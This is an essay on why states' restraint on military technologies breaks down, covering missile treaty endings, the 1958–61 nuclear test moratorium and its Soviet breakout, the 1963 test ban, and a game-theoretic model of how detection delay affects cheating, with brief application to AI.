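# National security and the breakdown of technological restraint: from the nuclear test moratorium to AI

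## What restraint on a military technology is, and the ways it ends

Technological restraint is a state's decision not to develop, test, deploy or use a technology that it could have. Governments have held back on nuclear tests, missiles, biological weapons and weather modification, sometimes by treaty and sometimes alone. A few of these decisions have lasted about half a century. Others collapsed within a few years, and the government that ended them usually cited national security. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI), where people who want to slow development are told that a rival would carry on.

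### Where a state can stop

A state can hold back a weapon at any of four stages: research, testing, deployment or use. Edward Teller, a designer of the American hydrogen bomb, planned a ten-gigaton nuclear weapon, some 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. It is an example of restraint at the research stage, and Matthijs Maas (2022), in *Paths Untaken*, an essay on technologies that states gave up, lists it among the projects that never got past planning. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union restrained testing between 1958 and 1961, when they stopped nuclear explosions but went on designing warheads. In 2019 Russia restrained deployment by pledging not to be the first to station ground-launched intermediate-range missiles in any region, though it remained free to build them. Restraint on use is narrower still. A 1977 convention forbids states to use weather modification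 against an enemy but allows peaceful cloud seeding.

The closer a state gets to deploying a weapon before it stops, the faster it can reverse that decision. A state with finished missiles in a warehouse can field them quickly, whereas one that never did the research may need years. But an early stopping point is harder for outsiders to check, since a satellite can photograph a launcher but not a design study. Maas reserves the word "restraint" for indefinite decisions, but temporary halts raise the same problem and should count as restraint too.

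### What it costs to leave

A moratorium is a temporary halt, usually made by political pledge rather than binding treaty, and it is the easiest form of restraint to leave. President Vladimir Putin announced Russia's moratorium on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and his foreign ministry ended it with a statement on 4 August 2025, as Liang (2025) reported in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. From the start, the pledge was to last only until American missiles of the same class appeared in a given region.

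A treaty is legally binding. A state that wants to leave one must either withdraw by the procedure in the text or break it, and a breach gives the other parties a legal grievance and a reason to drop their own obligations. A renunciation is a decision to give up a kind of weapon indefinitely. A state can make one alone, as the United States did with biological weapons in 1969, and no law then stops it from reversing the decision. To return to the weapon, however, it would have to replace whatever stocks, factories and experienced staff it had given up in the meantime.

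The legal form of a restraint is a poor guide to how hard it is to leave. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under it, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Russia exits nuclear treaty with U.S* (2025), so a party that left would have to build new ones. New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, was just as binding but mainly capped what each side deployed. On 6 February 2026, the day after it ended, the US under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno told a disarmament conference in Geneva that the United States "retains non-deployed nuclear capacity" for the president to call on. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, took this as a hint that the American arsenal could now grow.

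### Five ways out

Restraint can end through open breach, secret breach, lawful withdrawal, expiry or displacement. The history of the two missile treaties includes an example of each, although the breaches are partial or disputed.

In an open breach, a state does what it promised not to do and does not hide it. Russia did this in part in 2023, when it suspended New START and withheld the inspections and data that the treaty required, but promised to stay under the treaty's ceilings on weapons. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* of the treaty blames "destructive steps" by the United States for the suspension and adds that Washington made a matching promise on the ceilings. Without inspections, Russia's promise was hard to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have gone slightly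 over the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but outsiders could not establish whether it had.

Secretly breaking an agreement is attractive because the cheating state gets the weapon while its rival goes without. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of doing this under the INF Treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. Moscow denied that the missile broke the treaty's range limit. By 2019, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Liang cites, Washington had told its allies that Russia had deployed four battalions of the missile.

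The United States responded by lawfully withdrawing in 2019, which ended the treaty. Putin offered his moratorium and invited Washington to join only after that. The United States and its NATO allies refused almost at once, saying that Russia had already deployed the missiles it was offering not to deploy.

Unlike the other endings, expiry requires no decision. In September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty's end, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia's foreign minister then told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did, so a conditional moratorium replaced the binding treaty. In late September 2026 a Kremlin spokesman was still complaining that talks on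 a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

Displacement is the shift of effort from a restricted activity to a permitted one that serves the same purpose. The agreement stays in force but loses much of its effect. The INF Treaty covered only missiles launched from the ground, so the United States could deploy the Tomahawk cruise missile on ships but not on trucks. The US Army's new Typhon system, which troops took to the Philippines in 2024, is built around a version of a standard naval launcher and can fire the Tomahawk from land. The sea-based programme had kept both the missile and the launcher in service throughout the ban. Another American missile, the Precision Strike Missile, was originally designed for a maximum range of 499 kilometres, one kilometre short of the forbidden range. In October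 2021, two years after the treaty ended, the army tested it beyond that distance.

A gap in a treaty's coverage does not by itself prove displacement. New START left out tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and DiNanno called Russia's larger stock of them an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States. That is a fair complaint about the treaty's scope, but to show displacement he would also have to show that the limits on long-range weapons pushed Russian effort into tactical ones.

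### When security breaks restraint

Russia's foreign ministry justified ending its moratorium by citing Western missile deployments that, according to TASS's *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium on deployment of INF missiles*, "create a direct threat to Russia's security". NATO had charged that Russia never kept the moratorium, so this justification may have been a pretext. It may also have been sincere, but the restraint would have ended either way.

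The reason is the security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make its rival less safe and prompt the rival to respond. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates this with the British and German navies before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also cut off German trade and isolate German colonies, whatever Britain intended. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, feared an invasion, because a Germany that was superior at sea could land its army in Britain.

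Restraint can survive between rivals because technologies differ in military value, which is what a technology adds to a state's power to fight or deter, beyond what the state already has. A weapon's destructiveness is therefore a poor guide to its military value. Teller's ten-gigaton bomb would have been the most destructive weapon ever made, but it would have added almost nothing to the power of a state that could already destroy any city on earth. A crude atomic bomb, by contrast, transforms the position of a state that has no nuclear weapons.

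The calculation also includes what a state loses if only its rival gets the weapon. Jervis reads the American debate over the hydrogen bomb in this way. Opponents of a crash programme thought the American margin of safety was so large that even a Soviet lead would not endanger the country. Supporters held that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two camps disagreed about how far the existing arsenal could offset a Soviet lead.

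"Security breaks restraint" is therefore a claim about the conditions under which restraint ends. The claim becomes circular if a weapon's value is judged after the outcome, because any weapon left unbuilt can be said to have had no real value, and any weapon built can be said to have been too valuable to resist. No case could then count against the claim. Judging value by what the state's own officials believed before the outcome avoids this problem. The question is then what makes a state stop holding back from a weapon that it expects to add to its power. Possible reasons are the size of a rival's potential gain, the difficulty of proving compliance, and the arrival of war or a new threat. Low military value favors restraint and may explain why some restraints last.

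### Weapons that states left unbuilt

A blunter view is that the conditions hardly matter because states always end up building what is militarily useful. On this view, a state that declines a useful weapon falls behind those that adopt it, and must then copy them or lose. *Technological Change and the International System*, a 2021 article in the journal *World Politics*, gives this some statistical support. It covers two hundred years of technology adoption and finds that countries took up new technologies faster when power in the world was less concentrated, and competition therefore stronger. But this is an average across many technologies, and competition can speed up adoption in general while states still leave particular weapons unadopted.

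Maas has collected examples of such weapons. By his account, the United States dropped proposals for nuclear-powered cruise missiles and for space-based missile defences such as Brilliant Pebbles because of their risks and its treaty commitments. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, known as "death dust". States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. In many of his cases, people at the time thought the technology was inevitable. Some of these decisions look less final now than in 2022, since Russia has tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and the United States has resumed planning space-based interceptors. Even so, a delay of decades is longer than the blunt view allows for.

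Maas disputes the obvious objection that states would have raced for these technologies if they had worked and been worth the money. He regards it as a common misreading of decisions that had other causes, including infighting between institutions, political instability and diplomatic haggling. He concedes that some projects ended because officials thought them unworkable, too expensive or redundant with existing weapons. He finds real concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only "a few cases". This evidence is enough to show that states do not always race for a military technology, but it gives much less support to the idea that they forgo weapons they badly want. The abandoned nuclear programmes are the best evidence for that idea, because a first bomb is clearly valuable. Even so, some of those states were under an ally's nuclear protection,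 so a bomb of their own would have added less.

The evidence is also less well tested than the number of cases suggests. Maas says his longer list has about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more analysis. A similar collection, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, has three investigated cases, all civilian: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It lists nuclear, chemical and biological weapons only as plausible cases that nobody on the project has examined.

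Japan's Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who took power in the early seventeenth century, licensed and restricted gun-making but did not abolish it, and farmers went on using guns to hunt and to protect their crops. Japan was also at peace for most of Tokugawa rule, so it had little need for better guns. Maas includes this period as a 250-year ban on firearms, and it is one of the best-known examples of restraint. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun*, treats the story of the ban as a myth and traces most English-language accounts of it to a single 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English.

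Famous cases overrepresent failures of restraint, because the public remembers new weapons and broken treaties but mostly forgets cancelled projects, which may leave no record. These cases therefore cannot show how often restraint holds.

Maas thinks the undercount should make people somewhat less pessimistic about restraint in general, but not much less pessimistic about restraint on AI. The technologies that states gave up on their own tended to need long development, with an uncertain payoff and no profitable products along the way. Often a single institution controlled the work, or the public disliked it. He judges these features absent or weaker in AI, which also lacks many of the traits that have made coordinated weapons bans possible.

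## How the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 broke

From early November 1958 until the end of August 1961, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union exploded no nuclear weapons. All three had tested hydrogen bombs and wanted better ones, so this moratorium is a harder case than most of the cancelled projects in Maas's collection, where it is often unclear how much anyone wanted the weapon. It held that long even though the three governments had promised each other very little. The Soviet Union ended it with two days' notice, during a crisis over Berlin.

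### Why the three powers stopped

The pressure to stop testing came from fallout, the radioactive debris that nuclear explosions scatter. On 1 March 1954, local time, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. The test, named Bravo, had a yield of fifteen megatons, equal to fifteen million tons of TNT, instead of the expected eight. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a history with declassified American documents, cites a military analysis that found dangerous contamination over some 5,000 square miles. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to the death of one of them. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American warheads, denied that atmospheric tests harmed anyone's health, though its own studies had raised questions about radioactive strontium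 in food.

President Dwight Eisenhower was interested early on in halting nuclear tests, partly for the sake of appearances. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in May 1954, and he thought accepting a moratorium would put the Russians on the spot. But Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials held that the country had to keep testing to stay ahead in warhead technology. Eisenhower was unwilling to overrule them, and the United States kept testing for four more years.

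In March 1958 a government panel under the physicist Hans Bethe gave President Eisenhower a security argument for stopping nuclear tests. The panel expected the United States to lead the Soviet Union in nearly all weight classes of nuclear weapon by the end of the year, so a ban would preserve an American advantage. At the end of March the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its own tests. Moscow could also see advantages in stopping then. State Department analysts thought that the Soviets saw a ban as a way to keep other countries from getting the bomb with little sacrifice of their own, and Soviet designers had successfully tested a much more efficient type of hydrogen bomb only weeks before.

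Eisenhower made his offer on 22 August, a day after scientists from East and West finished a joint report on how to detect tests. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) said the United States would suspend testing for one year from the start of treaty talks, which he proposed for 31 October, unless the Soviet Union tested first. Any further year would depend on a working inspection system and progress towards other arms control agreements. Strauss had protested two days before the offer, and Eisenhower answered that the AEC's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future".

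Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted the date for the talks but did not agree to a moratorium, as the foreword to William Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985) points out. Ogle had helped run the American tests, and his book is the official insider's history. All three powers hurried to test before the talks began. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 20 September with two very large explosions. In the United States, the Livermore weapons laboratory, then under Edward Teller, wanted to test several small warheads for battlefield and defensive use before the halt. The U.S. Department of Energy's official list, *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), has 77 tests for 1958, up from 32 in 1957. A Pacific series that had begun in the spring accounts for part of the increase, but the approaching deadline plainly added to it.

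### Three years on weak promises

The moratorium almost failed in its first week. The Americans stopped testing on 31 October with their series unfinished, and the British stopped too, but the Soviet Union continued until 3 November. On 7 November Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, declared that the Soviet tests had relieved the United States "from any obligation" under its offer. He added that the United States would continue the suspension "for the time being", so the American halt now depended on the president's choice.

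Shortly before the one-year suspension was due to end, Eisenhower extended it to 31 December 1959 to give the talks more time, and Britain did the same. The next day, Time magazine reported, the Soviet Union announced that it would not resume testing until another country did. This went further than Eisenhower's pledge because it had no end date, but the Soviet Union did not specify which countries' tests would release it from the commitment.

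By December the talks had stalled over inspection. Harold Brown, a Livermore physicist at the negotiations, cabled the AEC that foolproof detection was impossible and that the United States should resume testing, according to a summary in the Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. In the public debate, Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York, said on television that the country could not afford to fall behind and could test underground without fallout, while the Democratic senator Hubert Humphrey wanted another year's suspension. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) announced on 29 December that the pledge would lapse on 31 December. The United States would then consider itself "free to resume nuclear weapons testing", but would give notice before doing so. In the meantime it would continue weapons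 research, design and laboratory experiments.

From 1 January 1960, the United States was committed only to announcing a test before it held one, yet it did not test for another twenty months. The most likely reason is that neither side wanted to be blamed for resuming tests, and that this fear did more than any of the pledges to keep the moratorium going. Time wrote in 1959 that the Soviet announcement left Washington to choose between accepting "the propaganda loss of starting first" and letting the suspension continue without the inspections it wanted.

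France was not part of the moratorium and exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960. Since France belonged to NATO, Khrushchev could have claimed that its test voided his own promise. He condemned the French tests but did not resume Soviet testing for another year and a half.

In the spring of 1960, the negotiators in Geneva came close to a treaty that would have banned all tests except small underground ones, which a separate moratorium would have covered. They left the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium for the heads of government to settle at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of a deal in Paris disappeared. The Geneva talks continued with little prospect of success.

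The United States was meanwhile losing its ability to test. According to the foreword to Ogle's history, the country dismantled most of its testing infrastructure in Nevada and the Pacific after 1958. Working notes in an archive of nuclear documents kept by ICAAD, a human rights organisation, record no budget for test readiness at the Nevada site between June 1960 and early 1961, only money for research on detecting other countries' underground explosions. On 25 January 1961, five days after John F. Kennedy became president, an AEC official asked for whatever progress the budget allowed towards a "more complete test capability".

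### The Soviet breakout

West Berlin was a Western-held enclave inside East Germany. In the summer of 1961 Khrushchev was threatening to sign a peace treaty with the East German government, which would then control Western access to the city. At a rally in Moscow on 21 June he repeated the threat and said the Soviet Union would resume nuclear tests as soon as the United States did.

Less than three weeks later he had dropped that condition. On 10 July he called his nuclear weapons scientists to the Kremlin and told them that tests would resume in the autumn. Wellerstein (2021), in *An unearthly spectacle*, a history of the largest Soviet bomb, describes the meeting from participants' memoirs. Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, argued that more tests were unnecessary. Khrushchev told him to leave politics to the politicians and said he would be "a jellyfish"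 if he listened to people like Sakharov. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, only Sakharov objected openly, arguing that new tests would yield little technically and would damage international security. *Sakharov*, Time's extract from his memoirs, confirms the 10 July date.

Sakharov had opposed testing for several years. In 1958 he calculated that each megaton of even a "clean" bomb, one designed to leave little debris, would cause about 6,600 early deaths worldwide over the next 8,000 years. He had also drawn up a plan for managing without tests, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) has reprinted from his memoirs. He wanted designers to rework the devices awaiting tests so that the armed forces could deploy them without testing. He wanted the government to invest in computers and in experiments that imitated parts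 of an explosion, and to drop the doctrine that no device could enter service without a test. If he was right, part of the military need for testing came from a rule the Soviet government could have changed.

The Soviet government announced on 30 August that it would resume testing, claiming that the Americans were about to start testing underground. The first explosion followed on 1 September. According to the foreword to Ogle's history, the Soviets conducted 45 tests in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton. The biggest, on 30 October, was a 100-megaton design that Sakharov's team had cut to half strength to reduce the fallout. This is the classic case of breakout, a rapid return to a restrained activity by a state that has prepared for it. Kennedy complained that the Soviets had prepared to test while they were negotiating.

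Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, responded by proposing an immediate ban on atmospheric tests. Kennedy then ordered American tests without waiting for Khrushchev's answer. The first, a small underground test in Nevada, took place on 15 September, two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing. Wellerstein writes that the AEC had only low-yield underground tests ready and that the White House worried they would look feeble beside the Soviet ones. American atmospheric tests did not resume until April 1962. The U.S. Department of Energy lists no American tests in 1959 or 1960, ten in 1961 and 96 in 1962, plus two joint tests with Britain that year.

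### What moved Khrushchev

Within a week, American intelligence analysts offered an explanation for the Soviet decision in a secret estimate of 7 September, *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), which the State Department's Office of the Historian has since published. They wrote that the Soviets' technical needs for testing had become more pressing with every year of the halt. They thought work on missile defence was probably the most urgent. The Soviets also had reasons to test very large warheads, very light ones and designs that used less nuclear material. The analysts thought these needs alone had not been enough to bring about the decision to resume testing.

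The analysts thought that in the spring of 1961 Soviet leaders probably expected the United States to test first. It made sense to wait, because the United States would take the blame and the Soviet Union would then be free to follow. By July or August it was clear that the Americans had not decided to test, and the Soviets had to choose whether to go first. Berlin was the deciding factor. The West had stood firm despite Soviet gestures such as an air show, a larger defence budget and a halt to troop cuts, and nuclear tests were a stronger threat. The analysts put the decision "probably in late July" and noted that preparations at the test sites had been under way for many months, in case the leadership wanted to test.

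The Soviet evidence supports some of this, but the timing is wrong. On 10 July Khrushchev told the scientists that he planned to resume testing, though he may not have given the final order until late July. The analysts dated the Soviet gestures over Berlin from midsummer, so these could hardly have failed by 10 July. Berlin could still have been a motive, since Khrushchev had been threatening the West over the city for months. In that case, tests were part of the campaign from an early stage, and the analysts were wrong to think he turned to them only after milder measures had failed.

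Khrushchev gave his reasons to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, in Moscow on the day the estimate was finished. The Soviet transcript, the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961), records him complaining that France had gone on testing in defiance of the United Nations and that world opinion had stayed calm. He called the American inspection scheme espionage. He said the Soviet Union had carried out fewer tests than the Western powers and was entitled to parity. He also blamed an American military mobilisation. This was partly advocacy, because Khrushchev wanted the support of the non-aligned countries and Nehru was one of their leaders. The mobilisation cannot have been the original reason, because Kennedy announced it on 25 July, two weeks after the meeting with the scientists.

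The argument about French testing is better, because France belonged to the opposing alliance and was learning from its tests while the Soviet Union abstained. But France had been testing since February 1960, so this explains a Soviet grievance better than it explains the decision in July 1961. Khrushchev's claim that the United States was about to resume testing has a similar weakness. Washington had openly declared itself free to test, and the Pentagon was pressing for it, but the United States had let its test sites run down and Kennedy had not decided to use them.

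Little Soviet evidence supports the idea that missile defence was the main technical motive. Khrushchev talked to Nehru about the 100-megaton bomb, which he called a weapon of last resort, though he was unlikely to tell an Indian visitor about secret missile defences. By Wellerstein's account, the same bomb had caught Khrushchev's imagination at the July meeting. The American analysts admitted they did not yet know enough about the new tests to tell what they were for.

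Wellerstein emphasises the Soviet weakness behind the display. The Soviet Union had tested intercontinental missiles but deployed hardly any, while the United States had many times more nuclear weapons, many of them around the Soviet borders. Khrushchev assured Nehru that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, but wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This weakness, and his belief that Kennedy was weak, gave Khrushchev reason to want a frightening weapon and to display it publicly.

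The tests may not have helped Khrushchev over Berlin. In a separate conversation with Nehru on 6 September 1961, he conceded that they had made Kennedy's position harder, because critics would accuse Kennedy of giving in to intimidation if he now sought a settlement (*Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers*, 1961, University of Maryland Digital Archive).

On balance, the Berlin crisis and the Soviet Union's strategic weakness best explain why the moratorium ended in 1961 and not a year earlier or later. The technical incentives to test had been growing since 1958 and made resumption attractive whenever the political damage seemed acceptable. The site preparations show that Moscow had kept the option of testing open, but they do not prove that it had always meant to resume. The United States also designed new warheads throughout the halt and planned, much less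 energetically, for tests of its own.

### Laboratories and armed services

Another explanation is that weapons scientists and generals undermined the moratorium from inside. They certainly tried in the United States. In 1958 Teller wanted John McCone, the AEC's next chairman, to lobby Eisenhower against the halt, but McCone did not want a confrontation and passed the job to Strauss. In January 1959 McCone pressed the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, to settle for a ban on atmospheric tests that still allowed underground ones. Dulles refused, because the Russians could then walk out of the talks and leave Washington with the blame. Teller argued that a country could cheat by muffling underground explosions, and the Pentagon kept calling for tests.

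The lobby had expert opponents. When Christian Herter, then acting secretary of state, asked in 1958 whether the country needed better small weapons, Bethe replied that improvement was possible but not critically important. The United States already had weapons of "every type in every yield". In early 1962 McNamara, the defence secretary, told a congressional committee that the nuclear balance would not shift to the Russians if the West did not test. A member of the British parliament cited this testimony in a question to Macmillan.

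Influential Americans lobbied loudly for new tests, but they did not make the United States break the moratorium. Eisenhower and Kennedy resisted them for twenty months after the American pledge not to test had expired. The case for testing became much stronger once the Soviet Union had tested, because a president who still refused would have to defend letting the United States fall behind.

It is less clear who pressed whom in the Soviet Union. Khrushchev claimed in his memoirs that scientists and the military had pushed him into testing, and the September estimate also relies on his word that Soviet commanders were demanding tests. This is weak evidence, because he had an interest in sharing the responsibility. The scientists learned of the decision when he announced it at the July meeting. Some of them were eager, however. One proposed the 100-megaton bomb, and Wellerstein reports that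 designers had been thinking about giant weapons since 1960, after reading about them in the foreign press. Even Sakharov led the project once he had lost the argument, hoping that an "absolute record" would make this the last series of atmospheric tests. The scientists shaped what the Soviet Union tested, but there is little sign that they forced Khrushchev to resume.

In *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* (*The Historical Journal*, 2026), Moore uses government archives and finds that Britain resumed testing after the Soviet breach with great reluctance and without strong lobbying by the armed forces or the atomic scientists. This makes Britain the clearest exception to the idea that weapons establishments always demand more tests. Moore concludes that the real purpose of the British tests was political, to support the United States, although ministers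 found it convenient to describe them as a technical necessity. Britain tested underground in Nevada, and in return the Americans used Christmas Island, a British site in the Pacific, for atmospheric tests.

Macmillan's public statements seem to contradict this. On 8 February 1962 he told the House of Commons that he had felt bound to accept "the military and scientific arguments" for preparing new tests, according to Hansard (1962), the parliamentary record. But Moore thinks this language was convenient, and he bases his conclusion on what officials told each other in private. In a 2023 conference talk, *‘So sophisticated and so barbarous’*, whose title quotes Macmillan's description of testing, Moore adds that the prime minister literally prayed for a ban and that Britain's weapons laboratory at Aldermaston worked to support one.

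An older view among historians is that Britain was able to favour a ban because it had already tested its hydrogen bomb and regained access to American nuclear secrets. Moore disputes this and argues that the British were always reluctant to test. But the access must have helped, since a country with American designs had less need of its own tests. In August 1958 Eisenhower and Strauss agreed to share weapon design information with Britain partly to secure its place in the moratorium. Britain resumed testing only after the moratorium had been broken, so its example cannot settle why Moscow resumed testing. It does show that a government can go back to testing for an ally's sake even when its own experts are unenthusiastic.

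### The treaty that moved tests underground

By 1962 American negotiators doubted that they could get a ban on all tests, which would have required inspectors on Soviet soil. James Goodby, who worked on the talks, recalled in an interview published by ADST, an American diplomatic history association, that he and a colleague drafted a second treaty that summer. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. In August the West offered the Soviets a choice between this treaty and a complete ban, and they rejected both.

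A year later the Soviets accepted the limited version of the treaty with very minor changes. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. In June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University, which Khrushchev praised warmly. Khrushchev had also fallen out with China, and Kennedy's envoy in Moscow thought Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China. Goodby gives much of the credit for the treaty to Macmillan, while the American Institute of Physics credits Sakharov with persuading the Soviet leadership to accept the American proposal.

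The American armed forces were harder to win over. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, still insisted that only energetic testing "in all environments" could keep the United States ahead in every area of nuclear weapons technology. The treaty needed the Senate's consent, and Burr and Montford judge that the chiefs could have blocked it by testifying against it. They supported it in return for four commitments, known as the safeguards. The government would run an active programme of underground tests, maintain strong weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric testing, and improve its ability to detect other countries' tests. The three powers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September.

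The treaty largely ended the fallout from American, British and Soviet tests that had alarmed the public since Bravo. It did much less to slow warhead development. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's list, the United States averaged about 23 tests a year from 1955 to 1957 and about 46 a year from 1964 to 1968, when all its tests were underground. Testing was displaced underground on a large scale, and the first safeguard made this official policy.

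The treaty did hold back one line of weapons. In March 1963 McNamara, with the chiefs' agreement, had set a formal requirement for the most powerful bomb that a B-52 bomber could carry. Wellerstein argues that the treaty effectively ruled out such weapons, because their designers needed atmospheric tests. But the services probably did not need the bomb they had asked for. The White House had already said of the giant Soviet bomb that weapons of that size "would not provide an essential military capability".

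France and China refused to sign the 1963 treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere for years, China until 1980. The three treaty powers did not resume atmospheric testing in response. Khrushchev had cited French tests as a reason to resume testing in 1961, but after 1963 both superpowers could meet most of their testing needs underground, so another country's atmospheric tests put less pressure on them.

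The third safeguard, readiness to resume, responded directly to the surprise of 1961. The United States would observe the treaty while keeping its own capacity for breakout. Engineers kept designing enormous bomb casings for atmospheric tests that might never happen, and the AEC commissioned Ogle's history as a guide for anyone who had to restart them. Readiness proved hard to maintain, and by 1985, according to the foreword to Ogle's history, the underground programme sustained only a small fraction of what a return to atmospheric testing would require.

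## Why fear of a rival's gain defeats a shared interest in stopping

Khrushchev ended the test moratorium openly, so Washington knew at once that it was over. Governments often have a worse fear, that a rival will continue in secret and one day have a weapon they lack. This fear can drive two states to go ahead even when both would prefer to hold back. When the United States decided to build the hydrogen bomb, it outweighed the advice of the government's own scientific advisers.

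### When trust is too risky

Jervis begins with the stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who work together can trap a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag, so none has a reason to desert companions he trusts. But each may desert because he suspects someone else will.

An example with invented numbers shows how much harm suspicion can do. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4, arming alone at 3, an arms race at 2 and holding back alone at 1. It should then hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If holding back alone would instead be a disaster worth −7, the state needs to be at least 90 per cent sure of its rival, even though it still prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome.

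Arms control is often harder than this, because a state may most want to arm while its rival does not. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and if the two sides play it only once, the rational choice is to arm. If they play it indefinitely, restraint becomes possible, because a state that cheats today may lose the benefits of cooperation later. Jervis argues that restraint is more likely when both sides gain more from it, when a race would hurt them more, when cheating brings smaller gains, and when each expects the other to cooperate.

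He puts most weight on how badly a trusting state would suffer if its rival cheated. A state that could survive the cheating does not have to react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was a stable island power and could take a relaxed view of upheavals on the Continent. Austria had strong neighbours on several sides and felt it had to suppress such upheavals.

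The severity of the security dilemma depends on weapons as well as geography. Jervis asks whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether states can tell their neighbours' defensive weapons from offensive ones. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and the weapons look the same, because a state that only wants safety then buys what an aggressor would buy. Europe before 1914 came close to this, at least in its leaders' minds. The dilemma almost disappears when defence has the advantage and the weapons look different. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and in return the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, so each gave up some ability to attack the other.

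No state can defend itself against nuclear weapons, but Jervis argues that they can have the same effect as a strong defence. If both sides can retaliate after any attack, neither has to match every addition to the other's arsenal.

But officials act on the danger they perceive, and they can overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia built one and if both did, but not if neither did. He concluded that Britain should build.

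### How fast detection has to be

A simple repeated game shows how the time it takes to detect cheating affects restraint. Let T be a state's payoff per period while it cheats undetected, R its payoff while both sides hold back, and P its payoff in an open race, with T > R > P. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a state gives to a payoff one period later. The rival detects cheating after k periods, and both sides then race forever.

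A state that keeps the agreement gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − d) today. A state that cheats gets T for k periods and P afterwards, which is worth

[T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k] / (1 − d).

Restraint is stable if keeping the agreement is worth at least as much as cheating. Multiplying both values by (1 − d) gives R ≥ T − d^k(T − P), and rearranging gives

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side compares what the cheater gains at first, T − R, with what it loses when its rival finds out, T − P. The left-hand side shrinks as detection takes longer, because a later punishment counts for less.

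Suppose T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and d is 0.9 per quarter, so a payoff a year away counts for about two-thirds of its face value. The right-hand side is then 0.5. Since 0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53 and to the seventh is 0.48, restraint holds only if cheating is detected within six quarters. Keeping the agreement is worth 30 in total, while cheating is worth 28.7 if detection takes six quarters and 30.9 if it takes seven.

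If the weapon has more military value and T rises to 9, the right-hand side becomes 0.75, and restraint survives a delay of only two quarters. Inspectors who work fast enough to protect an agreement on a marginal weapon could therefore be too slow to protect one on a decisive weapon. With more patience, represented by a discount factor of 0.95, restraint would survive a delay of five quarters.

Patience helps only because the cheater, once detected, is worse off than if it had kept the agreement. But a state that has secretly built a weapon may stay ahead after its rival finds out. If this lead is worth L per period, L replaces P as the cheater's payoff after detection. When L is at least as large as R, the cheater does better than an honest state until detection and no worse afterwards. No degree of patience can then sustain restraint, because the later periods, which a patient state weighs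 more heavily, contain no punishment.

| Payoff while cheating (T) | Payoff after detection | Longest delay that restraint survives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 6 quarters |
| 5 | 2 | 3 quarters |
| 9 | 1 | 2 quarters |
| 9 | 2 | 1 quarter |
| 5 or 9 | 3 or more | none |

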